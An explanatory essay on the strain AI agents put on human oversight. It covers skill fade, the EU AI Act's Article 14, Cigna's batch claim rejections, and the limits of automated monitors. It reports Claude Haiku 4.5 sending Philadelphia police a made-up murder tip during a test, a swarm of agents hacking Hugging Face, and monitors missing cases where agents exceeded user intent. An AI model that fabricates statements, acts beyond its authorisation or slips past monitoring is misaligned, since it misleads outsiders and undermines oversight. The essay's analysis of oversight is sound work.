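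Over time, supervisors may lose the skills they need. Neely cites the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed in 1983 that the better automation gets, the less practice its operators have for the moments when they must take over. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that AI agents now have the same effect and are designed with few of the tools users need to supervise them well. They want developers to give overseers' needs as much weight as agents' capabilities. Their position paper draws on other people's research and doesn't measure how fast skills fade.

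The supply of new supervisors may also shrink, as Catalini and colleagues expect, because AI does the routine work that used to train them. At Anthropic, the junior share of technical staff fell from 21% in early 2025 to 14%, and the junior share of technical hires fell from 27% to 9%. A whole industry can't hire experienced people from elsewhere, as one fast-growing company still can.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

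A case from 2026 shows how long an agent's mistake can go unnoticed. On 18 July, Anthropic was running an automated test where Claude Haiku 4.5 made up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. One page described an unsolved murder and had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. Claude wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the site gave no description.

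Anthropic had told Claude not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. But the instructions "did not rule out form submissions", according to the company's report, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Filling in a form is harmless on most websites, so a reviewer who sorted actions by type could easily have given the police tip low priority.

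The police learned of the tip when Anthropic told them on 7 October. Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticised the company for taking two months to report the tip. In total, Anthropic took 81 days to discover the tip and tell the police.

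The delay may have occurred because Anthropic's monitoring didn't cover this kind of action. These accounts don't mention overworked reviewers as a cause. Whatever the cause, slow detection lets mistakes accumulate. If an agent made one such mistake a week and each went unnoticed for 81 days, about 12 would be undiscovered at any time, by Little's law.

The spam filter limited the harm in this case, but it belonged to the police website, not to Anthropic. A company that relies on outsiders to stop its agents' mistakes shifts some of its oversight work to people who never agreed to do it.

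### Legal duties and named reviewers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those that rank job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

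These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them, as The National Law Review explained in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. An agent that writes ordinary code inside a software company would not normally count as high-risk, so most of the work in Anthropic's figures probably falls outside Article 14.

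Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum time per decision. Suppose an employer uses AI to rank 3,000 job applications and gives one trained person ten hours to oversee the ranking, or 12 seconds per application. A regulator might well decide that this isn't effective oversight, but nobody knows how much time regulators will consider enough, because the duty hasn't started to apply.

American health insurance shows what can happen when a rule requires a person to approve decisions but doesn't ensure that they review them carefully. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) reported in ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* that the insurer Cigna used a program to pick out claims to reject, and its doctors signed the rejections in batches. Over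 two months, the doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the article and said that the process helped it pay doctors faster. If the figures are right, the doctors signed almost all of these rejections without a real review.

Naming a reviewer makes someone answerable, which may encourage care, but it can also put the blame on an employee who never had enough time to check the work. Better evidence of review would include how long people spend on each case, how often they overrule the AI, and how many planted errors they catch. The last measure is the most useful, since someone can leave a case open for ten minutes without reading it.

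### Slowing the agents or automating the oversight

A company can keep its standard of oversight by letting agents do only as much as people can supervise. If it has 400 hours of reviewer time a week and wants 5% of actions reviewed for six minutes each, its agents can take at most 400 / (0.05 × 0.1) = 80,000 actions a week. Goldratt calls this subordination, and it means agents sit idle when reviewers have no time left.

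Whether a company should let an AI system take more actions than people can review depends on how much harm the unreviewed actions cause. Suppose each extra action is worth $1 to the company, and one in 100,000 causes a serious accident that a review would have prevented. If an accident costs $10,000, the expected harm is 10 cents per action, and slowing the system down to review everything would lose money. If an accident costs $1 million, the expected harm is $10 per action, and the extra actions aren't worth taking. As with other unvalidated work, a company that doesn't pay for the accidents may go ahead anyway.

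Slowing all agents to the pace of human reading would sacrifice a great deal of output. In the illustration with 45 times as much code, a company that wanted to review the same share of its code as before, without adding reading hours, would have to give up almost 98% of that code. Few would agree to that, and much of the code is probably harmless. Restricting what agents can access is more realistic. After discovering the false tip and similar incidents, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring will "reliably catch behaviors like these". The agents can keep working, but without the access that let them affect strangers.

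According to The Decoder, Anthropic has also argued more broadly that the world should have the option to slow or pause the development of the most advanced AI so that society and safety research can keep up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's securities filing to mean that it won't slow down alone. Competition makes that position understandable, but under that position the argument for a general slowdown has little effect until other companies agree, and they would need a way to check on one another. According to *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its systems and data and have them monitor figures such as those on oversight.

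The first argument for automated oversight is that only a program can look at all of the billion decisions made each month. A program also doesn't get tired after half an hour, and it can do investigations that people could hardly attempt. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes METR's inquiry into a swarm of AI agents that hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis of the evidence. If the average transcript had 1.5 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours for each one and about 65 years of full-time work for all 1,300.

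METR's investigators worried about whether they could trust what their AI told them. Tests of Anthropic's automatic approval system for Claude Code give some idea of how often AI judgments are wrong. The version Anthropic described in March 2026 wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. The system may still be better than a user who approves everything by habit, but it isn't good enough for actions that nobody can undo. A monitor built on a model similar to the agent's may also miss the same problems the agent does.

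Monitoring may also get harder. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tested leading models and found that many of the properties monitoring relies on are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. A company that automates its oversight therefore can't test the monitor once and assume it will work equally well on next year's agents.

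People's time is probably best spent on that testing. If a team plants 60 harmful actions among an agent's ordinary ones and the monitor catches them all, the team can be 95% confident that the monitor misses fewer than about 5% of similar actions. Like an insurer's random sample, the test doesn't have to grow with the AI's output. However, it covers only the kinds of harm the team has thought of, and the team might not have thought of a tip form on a police website.

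Automated oversight is therefore the only practical choice for most of what agents do, and limits on the agents make sense where a missed mistake would be serious and the monitor hasn't passed a recent test. Anthropic's rule for internet access combines the two by restoring the agents' access when the monitoring is good enough. The rule will work only if the company is willing to keep access off while the monitoring keeps failing its tests, even if competitors' agents are online.
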